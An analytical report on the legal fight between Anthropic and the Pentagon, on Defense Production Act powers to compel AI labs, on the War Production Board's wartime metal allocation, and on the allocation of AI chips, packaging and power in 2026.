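| Did Anthropic pose one? | No, because nothing suggested it would sabotage its models | Yes, because the Pentagon could not be sure Claude would perform as intended |
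| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism, which violated the First Amendment | Because the company refused an essential contract term |
| Did the company get a fair hearing? | No, it should have had one beforehand | Yes, it got prompt notice and a chance to respond afterwards |

The courts disagreed partly because of the difference between "adversary" and "any person," and partly because they reviewed different measures. Judge Lin reviewed a government-wide ban and a boycott by contractors, which the government's lawyers conceded no statute authorized. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only whether the Pentagon could keep a product out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, and a customer normally has wide freedom over what to buy.

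But the courts also disagreed about the facts. The D.C. Circuit gave weight to occasions when Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from doing what government users asked. Judge Lin found that the only refusal in the record before her involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. She also found that the Pentagon tests each model before using it and that Anthropic cannot alter or switch off a model once it is installed there.

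The Pentagon's defenders think the judge missed the practical point. Writing for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the military cannot plan around a supplier who reserves control over lawful uses. His concern is reasonable for a tool that commanders would rely on in combat, but it justifies buying another model more easily than telling contractors to stop all business with the company.

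Judge Karen Henderson dissented from the D.C. Circuit's 2-1 ruling. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in late November. For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but the California ruling rejects the wider ban and the boycott.

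No court had to decide whether Hegseth could have used the DPA. Judge Lin did treat his threat to use it as evidence against the government, because it implied that Anthropic was essential to national security a few days before officials labeled the company a danger. The two positions are less contradictory than they sound, because a buyer that depends on a supplier it distrusts has reason to compel the supplier or replace it. They are harder to reconcile with an email the Pentagon's negotiator sent Anthropic the day after the designation, saying the two sides were "very close."

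### Priority access to an existing model

Whether the government can legally compel a lab depends on what it orders the lab to do. The easiest order to defend would require the lab to fill the Pentagon's requests before other customers' when computing capacity is short. Title I of the Defense Production Act plainly covers such an order, and officials have used it this way for decades. The lab could not easily invoke the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear words from Congress before they let the executive claim a power of vast economic or political importance. A First Amendment claim would also be weak, because the lab would be delivering the same service to a different customer first.

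Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a company may normally refuse a priority order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed," but a lab that already sells the model could not use this exception. A company may also refuse a buyer who will not accept its regular terms of sale, unless Commerce directs otherwise. A priority order alone would therefore get Claude to the Pentagon sooner but leave Anthropic's usage limits in place.

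The lab would have a stronger case against a larger order. If the order took so much computing that hospitals and businesses lost service, the lab could argue that the government was in effect controlling the civilian market and had to make the findings about scarcity first. An order to hand over the weights would also be different, because a lab that sells only access does not supply weights.

### The same model without the contract's limits

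Hegseth probably wanted to remove two sentences from the contract, and whether the government can compel this is the closest legal question. The government would argue that the change leaves the product as it was, since the model's weights and capabilities stay the same. The president can allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary, and Commerce can override the rule about regular terms of sale. The government could also cite *Steuart*, in which the Supreme Court read nearly identical allocation language broadly.

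Anthropic would reply that its limits are part of the service it sells, and that it offers nobody an unrestricted Claude. The DPA does not clearly allow the government to demand a new product. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, notes that some agencies have claimed this power but thinks Congress would have had to state it clearly. The major questions doctrine supports his view, and the Supreme Court recently used it to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. The government would answer that the DPA, unlike the law behind the tariffs, exists to let presidents direct companies.

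Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favors the government. His view carries some weight because he later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. Judge Lin's finding that the limits on the Pentagon's use were purely contractual would also help the government, because it makes Claude look like the same product with or without them. The D.C. Circuit's emphasis on restrictions inside the model would help Anthropic, because changing the contract will not give the Pentagon what it wants if the model itself refuses a task.

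The First Amendment would probably not protect a simple refusal to sell. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) argues that such a refusal is not speech, even if the company refuses on principle and explains why. But if officials used the DPA to punish a lab for criticizing them, a court could strike down the order as retaliation even if the statute would otherwise allow it. *Steuart* left room for a similar objection.

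### Forced retraining

An order to retrain Claude so that it no longer refuses certain tasks would be the hardest to defend. Anthropic cannot update a model the way companies update ordinary software. According to the findings in California, it has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon then tests. That replacement looks very much like an item Anthropic does not supply.

The government could argue that retraining falls under the DPA because the Act's definition of "services" includes the development of a critical technology item. Officials would also have a stronger legal basis than the FBI had in 2015 and 2016, when it tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, an old law that lets courts issue orders supporting their other powers. A magistrate judge in New York refused, holding that the government wanted a power Congress had chosen not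 to grant. The DPA explicitly grants a power to compel, but a court might still hesitate to read it as letting officials redesign a company's product against its will, especially under the major questions doctrine.

The First Amendment argument is also strongest against an order to change a model's values. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a state could not make a website designer create wedding sites expressing a message she rejected. Anthropic trains Claude partly on a written statement of values, and could argue that an order to train those values out would force the company to produce expression it disagrees with. The government would answer that a model sorting surveillance data or selecting targets is a tool, and that nobody would take its output for Anthropic's opinion. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court treated some of the choices platforms make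 in arranging posts as protected expression, but several justices doubted how far this protection extends when an algorithm makes the choices. The issue is unsettled, and a court could avoid it by ruling on the statute.

Even a valid order might fail, because the few people able to do the work could resign if they objected strongly enough. Title I does not cover employment contracts, so the government could order the lab to retrain the model but could not make a particular engineer stay and do it.

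A lab that received any of these orders would probably comply under protest and within days ask a judge to suspend the order, because executives who simply refused would risk prosecution. Baker observes that a possible power is sometimes enough to make a company agree, even if no one uses it. The threat failed with Anthropic, but it may work better on a company that cares less about the point in dispute or cannot afford a year in court.

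### What the government would owe for a lab or its weights

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. It would not stop Congress from authorizing the seizure of a lab, but it would let the owners sue for payment, usually afterwards. The president cannot seize a lab simply by offering to pay, because after *Youngstown* the power to take property has to come from a law. The Defense Production Act no longer contains its old requisition power, so taking model weights outright would probably require a new statute.

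Compensation normally means fair market value, or what a willing buyer would have paid a willing seller. For an entire leading lab this could run to hundreds of billions of dollars, and the parties would argue about how much of the price reflected profits that might never come. A temporary seizure would cost less, but the wartime cases show that the government would still have to pay. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the Supreme Court made the government pay for operating losses it had caused while holding a coal mine during a labor dispute. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Army had held an Omaha laundry for more than three years, and the Court required payment for the customers the business lost as well as for the use of its building and machines. A lab whose customers moved to a competitor during a seizure could make the same claim.

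Model weights are harder to value because the government could copy them while the lab kept its own copy. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property, and that disclosing one can amount to a taking because its value depends on keeping it from others. The fair price might resemble a license fee if the Pentagon kept its copy secret and used it only for its own work, but the owner could claim most of the model's value if the Pentagon gave the copy to rival contractors or let it leak.

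If the government issues an order without taking possession of a company's property, it may owe nothing beyond the contract price. In 1942 the War Production Board closed most of the country's gold mines to free miners and equipment for more useful metals. The owners sued, and in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) the Supreme Court held that the government owed them nothing because it had only regulated the mines and never occupied or used them. Customers have even less protection. During the First World War the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output, and a buyer named Omnia lost a valuable contract for some of it. The Court ruled in 1923 that the government owed Omnia nothing because it had taken the steel but not the contract. A hospital or software company that lost its AI service to a defense order would probably go uncompensated too, and a lab ordered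 to halt a training run would have to show that its case differed from the gold mines' to win compensation.

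## How the War Production Board divided scarce materials

Laws put defense orders ahead of civilian ones but did not specify which defense orders a copper mill should fill first when it could not fill them all. Between 1940 and 1943, American officials tried ranking the orders, then telling each factory how much it could buy, and finally giving a fixed quantity to each claimant agency, such as the Navy, that requested materials for its contractors. The agency then divided that quantity among them.

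### Priority ratings

Priority ratings ran from A to C, with ten numbered grades under each letter, and a supplier had to fill an A-1 order before an A-2 order. Contractors could apply their own contract's rating to the parts they ordered. In principle, this system would direct steel to the most important work without officials in Washington needing to know the total supply.

Nobody had to keep the total of A-1 orders below the supply of materials. An official used up nothing by granting an A-1 rating, but he might be blamed if he granted a lower one and the project ran late. Contractors had the same reason to put the highest rating they could on every part. Ratings crept upward until the top one meant very little, a process known as priority inflation. Landon-Lane and Rockoff write that an A-1 rating became merely a "hunting license" for materials.

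In November 1941 officials split the A-1 rating into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j. Applicants still had reason to ask for the top grade, and officials later had to add higher ratings, the highest of which was AAA.

The Office of Production Management's *Report on Allocations and Priorities of War Materials* (1942) shows how crowded the upper part of the scale was. In November 1941, 97.5 percent of the copper officials were distributing went to orders rated A-1 to A-10. At that rate, these orders would take 1,708,000 of the 1,752,000 tons expected in 1942, leaving 44,000 tons for everyone else in a country that had used about a million tons in 1940. The A ratings covered machine tools and some civilian health needs as well as weapons, so not all of this copper was going to the armed forces. Still, a class that includes nearly every order is little use for ranking them. The office conceded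 that ratings alone could no longer control the flow of scarce materials in all cases.

When two orders had the same rating, the supplier filled the older one first. *Full Tide of War*, part of the Bureau of the Budget's 1946 history, explains that the Navy might get electrical equipment for ships a year from launching while the Army waited for something it needed urgently. The rule rewarded ordering early and ordering too much. Some shipyards held steel they could not use for 18 months while the Navy badly needed escort vessels to fight submarines. In the summer and fall of 1942, dozens of production lines, and perhaps hundreds, stopped briefly because materials had run out.

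Priority ratings work much better when few orders have them, because moving a handful of orders to the front of the line delays the others only slightly. According to an article the U.S. Naval Institute published in August 1943, a flood of requests for special ratings in one field usually meant that something more basic had gone wrong there, and a higher rating would not fix it.

### The Production Requirements Plan

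The next system, the Production Requirements Plan, began as a voluntary experiment in late 1941. In October 1942 the WPB made it compulsory for about 10,000 of the larger war contractors. Each firm had to report the orders it held, the ratings on them, its stocks of raw materials and the amounts it needed. The list of materials was long and included many chemicals. WPB staff were to add up the reports, compare the totals with the expected supply, and tell each plant how much of each material it could buy and which ratings it could use.

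This took the power to rate orders for raw materials away from contractors. It also promised the WPB its first figure for total demand based on what factories were actually using. The services' own estimates could be wildly wrong. According to Gropman's *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, the Army and Navy Munitions Board had estimated that a 4-million-man army would need 25,000 tons of copper for the first two years of war, when the real requirement was close to a million tons. The firms' reports also exposed large excess stocks.

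The War Production Board (WPB) had too many decisions to make. If 10,000 firms each reported on only 20 materials, it would have had to settle 200,000 quantities every quarter, and every delay would have left a factory unsure of what it could buy. The staff also dealt separately with firms at every level of the same supply chain. They could easily grant a tank builder all the steel it requested but give its gear supplier only three-quarters of its own request, and the extra steel would then sit in the tank plant for lack of gears.

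Landon-Lane and Rockoff cite an earlier study that blamed the plan's failure on understaffing, haste, and opposition inside the WPB. The Army's supply organization and some large manufacturers attacked the plan as unworkable. That November, Time wrote that it had strangled in its own red tape.

The Production Requirements Plan was never fairly tested, because the WPB announced its replacement on November 2, about a month after making it compulsory. A larger staff and another six months might have improved it, but the WPB would still have been deciding for thousands of plants whose work it knew mainly from forms.

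### The Controlled Materials Plan step by step

Ferdinand Eberstadt, who ran the WPB's materials work until Nelson dismissed him, drew the new system from several proposals. A WPB committee had come back from England recommending the British method of allocating steel. A group of automotive engineers wanted to give each prime contractor warrants for the materials his contracts required. The armed services wanted a fixed percentage of each material to share out themselves. Eberstadt brought the groups together behind locked doors, along with some British advisers he had flown over, and reached a compromise.

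The Controlled Materials Plan (CMP) covered only steel, copper and aluminum. These metals went into nearly every weapon, so a service that had to build fewer tanks for lack of steel would also need less rubber and fewer workers. The plan depended on the allotment, a fixed quantity of a metal that a user could buy in a given period. For products made for a particular agency, such as tanks and ships, it worked like this:

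1. Each subcontractor wrote a bill of materials for its product. The prime contractor, which held the government contract, combined these with its own bill and sent the total to the claimant agency.
2. The claimant agency used the bills to estimate how much metal its whole program would need in a given quarter, and sent the estimate to the WPB.
3. The WPB estimated how much of each metal would be available.
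4. Its Requirements Committee, on which the agencies had seats, heard their claims. The chairman then gave each agency an allotment.
5. The agency cut its program to fit.
6. It divided the allotment among its prime contractors, giving each one an approved production schedule and an allotment number that served as a ration ticket.
7. The prime contractor kept enough to cover its own purchases and passed the rest, with the number, to its subcontractors, who did the same for theirs.
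8. The metal mill filled orders that carried an allotment number and reported its shipments to the WPB.

The War Production Board's 1942 instructions to manufacturers, *Controlled Materials Plan*, also let an agency ask for the lead time, the number of months between the mill's delivery of the metal and the government's acceptance of the finished weapon. Without this figure, an agency might claim steel for the quarter when it wanted its tanks instead of the quarter when the builder had to start cutting plate.

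Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Army wanted 500 tanks and asked for 20,000 tons of steel, and the committee allowed it 16,000. The Army could build 400 tanks, or it could build all 500 and use steel meant for trucks to cover the shortfall. If it settled on 400, the tank builder might keep 10,000 tons for hulls and pass 6,000 to the firms that made tracks, turrets and gears, without the WPB needing to know who those firms were.

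Officials could add up allotments and compare the total with the supply, which they could not do with ratings. An agency could not allot more metal than it had received, so it had to give up one of its own programs to get more metal for another. Under the ratings, a new claim had usually reduced somebody else's supply. Once the Requirements Committee had approved a program, ratings no longer affected its deliveries of the three metals, although suppliers still used them for everything else.

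The Controlled Materials Plan also moved most of the detailed decisions out of the War Production Board (WPB). Landon-Lane and Rockoff emphasize this because historians have often described the plan as the point when the United States adopted central planning. It left more decisions to the agencies and their contractors than the Production Requirements Plan had, and it covered fewer materials. But the WPB still decided how much steel the Army, the Navy and civilians would each get, a much larger decision than which factory received it.

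Although the plan was comparatively simple, officials still had to allot 13 categories of carbon steel, 10 of alloy steel and 21 of aluminum separately, by Gropman's count. The WPB ran classes for businessmen and officers in Washington and around the country before the plan began on a trial basis in April 1943. The plan remained in force until the end of the war.

### Products with many buyers

Passing allotments down a chain of contracts made sense for ship hulls but not for ball bearings, because a bearing maker might sell to a navy yard, a truck plant and a bakery in the same week and would have had to collect a few pounds' worth of allotment from each. The WPB therefore classed such goods as "B" products. Their makers applied directly to the WPB for the metal they needed, with a separate application for each type of product. The official list, also titled *Controlled Materials Plan* and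 dated December 21, 1942, included electric motors, spark plugs, bicycles, industrial sewing machines and glue pots.

In 1944, 30 percent of the carbon steel went to the War Production Board office that handled these goods and to reserves for construction and repairs, according to the board's *War Production in 1944* (1945). About half of that steel eventually went to military or export uses.

Small firms filed most of the applications. In late 1943, 85 percent of the applications for steel accounted for only 10 percent of the steel requested. The WPB simplified the procedure the next year, which cut applications under the plan from 210,000 a year to 120,000. It also moved more than half of the remaining applications to its field offices.

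### Carbon steel at the end of 1943

Figures that Landon-Lane and Rockoff took from the WPB's records show how the division worked in the fourth quarter of 1943.

| Carbon steel, October to December 1943 | Million short tons | Compared with estimated supply |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated supply | 15.376 | |
| Claimant agencies' requests | 19.599 | 27.5 percent above |
| WPB's allotments to the agencies | 16.898 | 9.9 percent above |
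| Agencies' allotments to prime contractors | 15.890 | 3.3 percent above |

The agencies had good reason to ask for too much, since they expected the WPB to cut whatever they requested. The WPB refused them about 2.7 million tons, or 14 percent. Even so, it handed out roughly 1.5 million tons more than it thought would exist. (Landon-Lane and Rockoff's own table puts the allotment slightly lower, at 16.699 million tons, which would still be 8.6 percent above supply.)

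The WPB deliberately allotted more metal than it expected the mills to supply, because some allotments always went unused. An agency's intended plant might have too few workers or machines to use the steel, or the agency might change its program too late to move the metal elsewhere. Contractors sometimes received more than they needed and failed to pass on the rest. If the WPB had allotted exactly the expected supply, the mills would have had too few orders. Landon-Lane and Rockoff mention another possible motive, that officials wanted to keep the mills under pressure to produce as much as they could.

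In this case the agencies passed on about a million tons less than they had received, which removed two-thirds of the excess. Losses further down the chain probably removed much of the rest, though there are no figures for them. The method depended on guessing how much would go unused. Early in 1944 the agencies told the WPB that they had become better at using their allotments, so the old margin might now be too generous.

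Landon-Lane and Rockoff argue from the unused allotments that the metals cannot have been very scarce by late 1943, because people do not neglect ration tickets for something they desperately need. The case is strong for aluminum, since the WPB allotted 7 percent less of it than the expected supply and the agencies passed on even less. Aluminum production had already peaked that October, and copper production in June, because orders fell.

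The argument is weaker for steel. The WPB reported that carbon steel was the main limit on programs in the first quarter of 1944, and it had to set special quotas for steel plate. One agency's unused allotment did not help another that was short, because the plan provided no market for trading allotments. But by the second quarter, the WPB said, the limits on war production were manpower and certain components rather than the supply of metal.

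### Parts, tires and lumber

Under the Controlled Materials Plan, a shipyard could receive steel without receiving the valves it needed to finish a ship. Valves, motors and bearings were often scarcer than metal, and several programs competed for the same parts. Suppliers still filled orders for these parts by priority rating and date, so the old problems with that system continued.

In February 1943 the WPB began to control the production schedules of the scarcest parts. Manufacturers had to report their orders and delivery dates, and could ship some items only on a schedule the WPB had approved. The WPB could move orders from an overloaded plant to one with spare capacity. In June it added a voluntary scheme that traced each part to the weapon it was for, and in September it made the scheme compulsory. By February 1944 officials had to simplify the scheme because paperwork had made it unworkable,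 much as had happened with the Production Requirements Plan.

The WPB later allotted other goods when ratings failed to divide them sensibly. The Army, for example, could predict its need for replacement truck tires and ordered them far ahead. Manufacturers building trucks for the Army did not know as early how many they would make, so their tire orders had to wait behind earlier ones. In 1944 the WPB stopped filling tire orders in the sequence they arrived and set quarterly quotas for each size. It also began to allot lumber, partly because buyers had been placing the same order with several mills to make sure one delivered.

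Ratings stayed in use because allotments were too slow for emergencies. The Manhattan District, which built the atomic bomb, used ratings, metal allotments and directives that overrode ordinary production, according to its internal history, *General Priorities Program*.

### Did the plan win the production war?

For decades most historians thought the Controlled Materials Plan had rescued the mobilization. The most influential was the journalist Eliot Janeway, who wrote in 1951 that the plan "flooded the fighting fronts with firepower." His evidence was that munitions production rose from just over $30 billion in 1942 to just under $60 billion in 1943. R. Elberton Smith's 1959 official history of the Army's economic mobilization compared the plan's launch to D-Day.

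Landon-Lane and Rockoff object that annual totals don't show what happened within 1943. The WPB's monthly index of munitions production had already reached 86 percent of its wartime peak by July 1943, when the plan became compulsory. Kuznets's quarterly estimates of war output, which allow for the inefficiency of new munitions plants, rose only 2.3 percent between the second and fourth quarters of that year.

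They also tested statistically for breaks in trend, finding the month in which the average growth of a series changed most clearly and checking whether the change was too large to be chance. Total munitions output had breaks in January 1942 and December 1943. The index grew by about 0.7 points a month before the first break and 4.4 points a month between the two, then declined by 0.8 points a month. Aircraft, ships and communications equipment followed the same pattern, with the second break somewhere between November 1943 and April 1944. Growth in gun output slowed in January 1943, and growth in ammunition output sped up in February, before the trial had started. None of the series sped up in April or July 1943.

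The plan could still have helped by saving metal or labor. Shipyards' steel stocks fell to a low relative to use in August 1943, as they should have if the plan had discouraged hoarding, but then they rose again. Output per hour in the yards of the Maritime Commission, which built cargo ships, rose by about 12 percent between July and the peak a few months later. The plan could have contributed at most that much there, and long runs of identical ships probably explain most of the gain. In aircraft, the office that distributed some types of aluminum seems to have exaggerated its needs for the plan's first two quarters without cutting production to match its allotment, yet output kept rising.

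Landon-Lane and Rockoff doubt that manufacturers changed their behavior as soon as the WPB announced the plan in November 1942, as some defenders might argue, because the WPB had little credibility by then. Business Week put quotation marks around the word "final" when it reported the final plan. A firm that expected strict rationing in a few months also had a strong reason to hoard in the meantime.

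Janeway's claim cannot be right, because a system that started in the spring of 1943 cannot have caused a surge that began in January 1942. The plan may still have had an effect. In one test, Landon-Lane and Rockoff estimated that it added 1.2 percentage points to the monthly growth of munitions output, after allowing for the number of unemployed workers still available. The margin of error was more than five points either way, so the test could have missed a substantial benefit or some harm.

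The comparison is also limited because the WPB already controlled metal before July 1943, through ratings, many bans on civilian uses and, from October 1942, the Production Requirements Plan. The tests can show whether output grew faster when officials replaced one set of controls with a better one, but not what would have happened without any controls.

In his memoir, Nelson argued that the CMP came too late in the process to give the WPB real control, because the services had already signed their contracts. He had reason to play down a plan so closely associated with Eberstadt, but the unused allotments suggest that he was partly right. In 1951, during the Korean War, officials brought back a CMP for defense production to replace what Time called a "tangle of stopgap priorities." They evidently thought the plan divided metal better than priorities did, which is a more modest claim than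 Janeway's and easier to believe.

### Building time and the gold rush

Landon-Lane and Rockoff think munitions deliveries were slow in 1942 because plants took time to build, and rose sharply in 1943 because the new plants were finished. They compare the mobilization to the California gold rush of 1849 because the government offered prices well above production costs, and companies and workers hurried to take advantage. Real after-tax corporate profits rose from $6.1 billion in 1939 to $9 billion in 1942. Alcoa, which critics had accused of expanding too slowly, tripled its aluminum production between 1941 and 1943 once government-financed plants offered it good profits at little risk. Henry Kaiser, an outsider, went into ships, steel, magnesium and aircraft. One Indiana town grew from 800 people to 15,000 as workers came looking for jobs at a new DuPont powder plant.

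The time needed to build or convert factories is the more convincing half of the explanation. It fits the smooth rise in output through 1942 and 1943. It also fits the index for combat and motor vehicles, which shows no break in January 1942. Landon-Lane and Rockoff point out that this index included trucks, which the Army could take straight from existing civilian production lines. Truck output therefore did not have to wait for new or converted factories.

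The gold rush is a looser analogy, offered tentatively. High profits show that firms had an incentive to expand, but they would have had one under almost any system of controls. In 1849 the miners decided where to dig, whereas in 1942 the government chose the products, paid for many of the factories and restricted what else they could make. It also held down prices, and when the price of copper cannot rise, the buyer who needs it most cannot outbid the others, so someone has to decide who gets it. Profits therefore help explain why companies built new capacity, but they explain much less about how a mill chose between the Army and the Navy in a particular month.

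### Bans on civilian goods

The simplest way to free metal and factories for the war was to stop making other things. In August 1941 the Supply Priorities and Allocations Board began ordering cuts in civilian production, starting with cars. On October 9 it stopped nonessential construction, and on October 21 it told manufacturers to stop using copper in almost all civilian products. It also sharply limited production of refrigerators, vacuum cleaners and metal office furniture. Civilian car production ended in February 1942.

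A ban needed much less information than an allotment. One order could cover a whole industry, inspectors could easily see whether a plant was still making cars, and nobody had to calculate how much chrome to allow for bumpers. Besides metal, stopping car production freed the floor space, machine tools and skilled workers that the munitions industry lacked. American companies had built 4.7 million cars in 1937, more than three-quarters of the world's output, and only about 3,100 aircraft. Nelson and his colleagues agreed on the day of the Pearl Harbor attack that converting the car industry was their "first and biggest item."

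National accounts show roughly how much the war took from the rest of the economy. These are the economist John Kendrick's figures, as Landon-Lane and Rockoff report them, in billions of dollars at 1943 prices.

| | 1941 | 1943 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 155.2 | 190.7 | +35.5 |
| National security spending | 14.4 | 80.4 | +66.0 |
| Everything else | 140.8 | 110.3 | −30.5 |

A little over half of the extra war spending came from growth in the economy, and the rest came from a 22 percent fall in all other spending. Bans account for only part of that fall, because private building and investment also shrank, and people had other reasons to spend less. The figures also depend on wartime prices, which are a poor measure of what a bomber was worth. Still, the switch was too large for officials to have relied on growth alone, even though *The Economics of America's World War II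 Mobilization*, by Losman, Kyriakopoulos and Ahalt, describes the expansion of industrial production from 1940 to 1944 as the largest in American history.

The bans on civilian production probably did more than the Controlled Materials Plan (CMP) to start the surge in munitions output. Output began growing sharply in January 1942, when the government was shutting down civilian production lines and the CMP was still more than a year away. The declaration of war, a large volume of new contracts and the creation of the War Production Board came in the same weeks, so there is no way to measure the effect of the bans alone.

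Military priorities could also be carried too far. Nelson wrote that the Army's supply chiefs opposed steel for farm machinery, and that Somervell insisted nobody needed repair parts, even for coal-mining equipment. Nelson may have exaggerated, since Somervell was an old opponent of his. But the economy could not run for long without spare parts, and munitions workers needed buses and tires to get to the factory.

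Newsprint was scarce, so the WPB limited how much each publisher could have. The Army considered comic strips a waste and wanted the WPB to stop newspapers from printing them. Nelson refused, because a government that could forbid comic strips to save paper could forbid political cartoons for the same reason, and eventually some editorials.

Bans also yielded most of their savings early. By 1944 the WPB's Office of Civilian Requirements received less than 1.5 percent of the country's carbon steel. Railroads, farms and the oil industry had separate allotments, but cutting those would soon have hurt war production too.

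## How scarce chips, power and computing time could be divided

The War Production Board could divide steel because American mills made it and officials knew roughly how much they would make. A government would find it harder to divide AI chips in late 2026 because most of the factories are in Asia, their owners choose which customers to supply, and finished chips cannot be used until there is electricity to run them.

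### What was scarce in late 2026

A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, prints the circuits of an AI processor on a silicon disc called a wafer. Other factories make high-bandwidth memory, which supplies the processor with data fast enough to keep it running. A packaging plant then joins the processor and memory into one unit. Companies such as Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design the leading AI chips, and the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) does most of the printing and most of the packaging.

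TSMC's most advanced lines (3 nm and 2 nm) and its main packaging process, CoWoS, were still short of capacity in September, according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*. TSMC's chairman had called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" in July, as Wang (2026) reported in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gives an estimate of 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and a plan for 260,000 by 2028. The machines for a new packaging line take at least seven to nine months to arrive, according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, so machines ordered at the start of a crisis would add no capacity for most of a year.

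The International Energy Agency (IEA) tracks shortages of chips and power equipment because they affect how much electricity AI will use. According to its *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, high-bandwidth memory will stay short until at least the end of 2027. Orders for gas turbines rose 70 percent in 2025, and transformers are scarce as well. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *IEA 2026 electricity report* cites an IEA count of more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects waiting for a grid connection worldwide. That figure includes wind farms, solar farms and batteries, so it doesn't measure how much power AI needs. *Key questions on energy and AI*, a June presentation (Kauf, 2026), plots the delays from all these bottlenecks on a scale that runs to six years.

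The IEA's report projects that data centers will use 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from 485 in 2025. The projection has changed little since 2025, although investment in data centers has surged, because the IEA thinks bottlenecks make much faster growth unlikely before 2030. According to a Chinese news report, 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报* (2026), the IEA warns in its annual outlook, published in November, that the surge in investment is pushing power grids toward their limits.

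The United States had nearly three-quarters of the most advanced AI computing clusters already running in May 2025, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026).

| Input | Who controls it | How much lies outside US jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge fabrication | Mainly TSMC | Most of it, in Taiwan, though TSMC also has plants in Arizona |
| Advanced packaging | Mainly TSMC, with some work going to Amkor, UMC and Intel | Most of it; some wafers made in Arizona may still have to go to Taiwan for packaging |
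| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States | Most of it |
| Turbines, transformers and power electronics | A few large manufacturers in several countries | A large part, including some components that come mainly from China |
| Grid connections | Utilities, grid operators and their regulators | None, for a data center in the United States |
| Chips already installed | Cloud companies and labs | A little over a quarter in May 2025 |

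### Contracts, queues and suppliers' choices

No American official decides who gets these inputs. TSMC does much of the allocating when it tells each chip designer how much capacity to expect. Nvidia and Apple get the largest shares, and in September Chen reported that Amazon's chip unit was getting more of the 3 nm lines. Morgan Stanley expected AMD's share of packaging to grow in 2027 and Nvidia's to shrink (Yang, 2026, *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*). The designers then choose among their own customers, and labs secure computing time from cloud companies through contracts that often run for years.

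Firms outside this circle can do badly. *AI strains mature-node and packaging capacity* (Chen, 2026) describes how, by July, the shortage had spread to older production lines and independent packaging companies, and some chip designers had orders from customers but no factory to fill them. Prices limit some of the demand, and TSMC was considering a 20 percent increase for packaging, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. If TSMC charged whatever its most desperate customer would pay, it would hardly need to ration at all, but it evidently prefers to keep its large customers supplied.

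Data center operators buy much of their electricity through long-term contracts, including with existing nuclear plants. They have to queue for grid connections, which encourages overclaiming much as wartime ratings did. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its life, so a developer has good reason to apply in several places and keep whichever connection comes through first, as lumber buyers did with sawmills in 1944. According to the IEA, operators also often request larger connections than they need at first and fill them gradually.

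Some developers are trying to avoid the queue for grid connections by building their own gas plants. They have to install 30 to 70 percent more capacity than the data center will draw, because its load varies and its power supply must never fail. They also have to wait for turbines. Only about a fifth of these American projects had started clearing land or building when the IEA checked satellite images.

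### Export licenses as a form of allocation

The federal government mostly affects the division of chips at the border. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider license applications for selling China chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, which is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips. It had previously presumed that it would refuse them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets conditions that put American buyers first:

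- The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order for any of its advanced chips, "taking into account normal lead times."
- It must also certify that the sale will not divert foundry capacity from chips of the same or a more advanced kind for American users.
- The total processing power of a given chip that it ships to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers.

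If Nvidia had sold 200,000 units of a chip in the United States, it could send up to 100,000 to China. This cap is the closest equivalent in current American policy to a War Production Board (WPB) allotment, and officials can check it by counting units. The other conditions are much weaker. Nvidia does not run the foundry, so it can only estimate what TSMC would have made instead. Long waits are also treated as normal lead times when every buyer waits many months.

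On January 14 Trump also imposed a 25 percent duty on imports of some similar chips when they do not help build up the American technology supply chain, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). An independent laboratory in the United States has to test chips from each shipment before export, so an H200 made in Taiwan would have to enter the country on its way to China and would probably owe the duty.

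On November 16 the Commerce Department added restrictions on AI chip sales to data centers in countries under American arms embargoes (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). It also required new licenses for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk that buyers would pass the chips on. These measures aim to keep chips away from China. They increase the American supply only if the manufacturer can sell the same chips to American buyers or use the factory time to make other chips for them.

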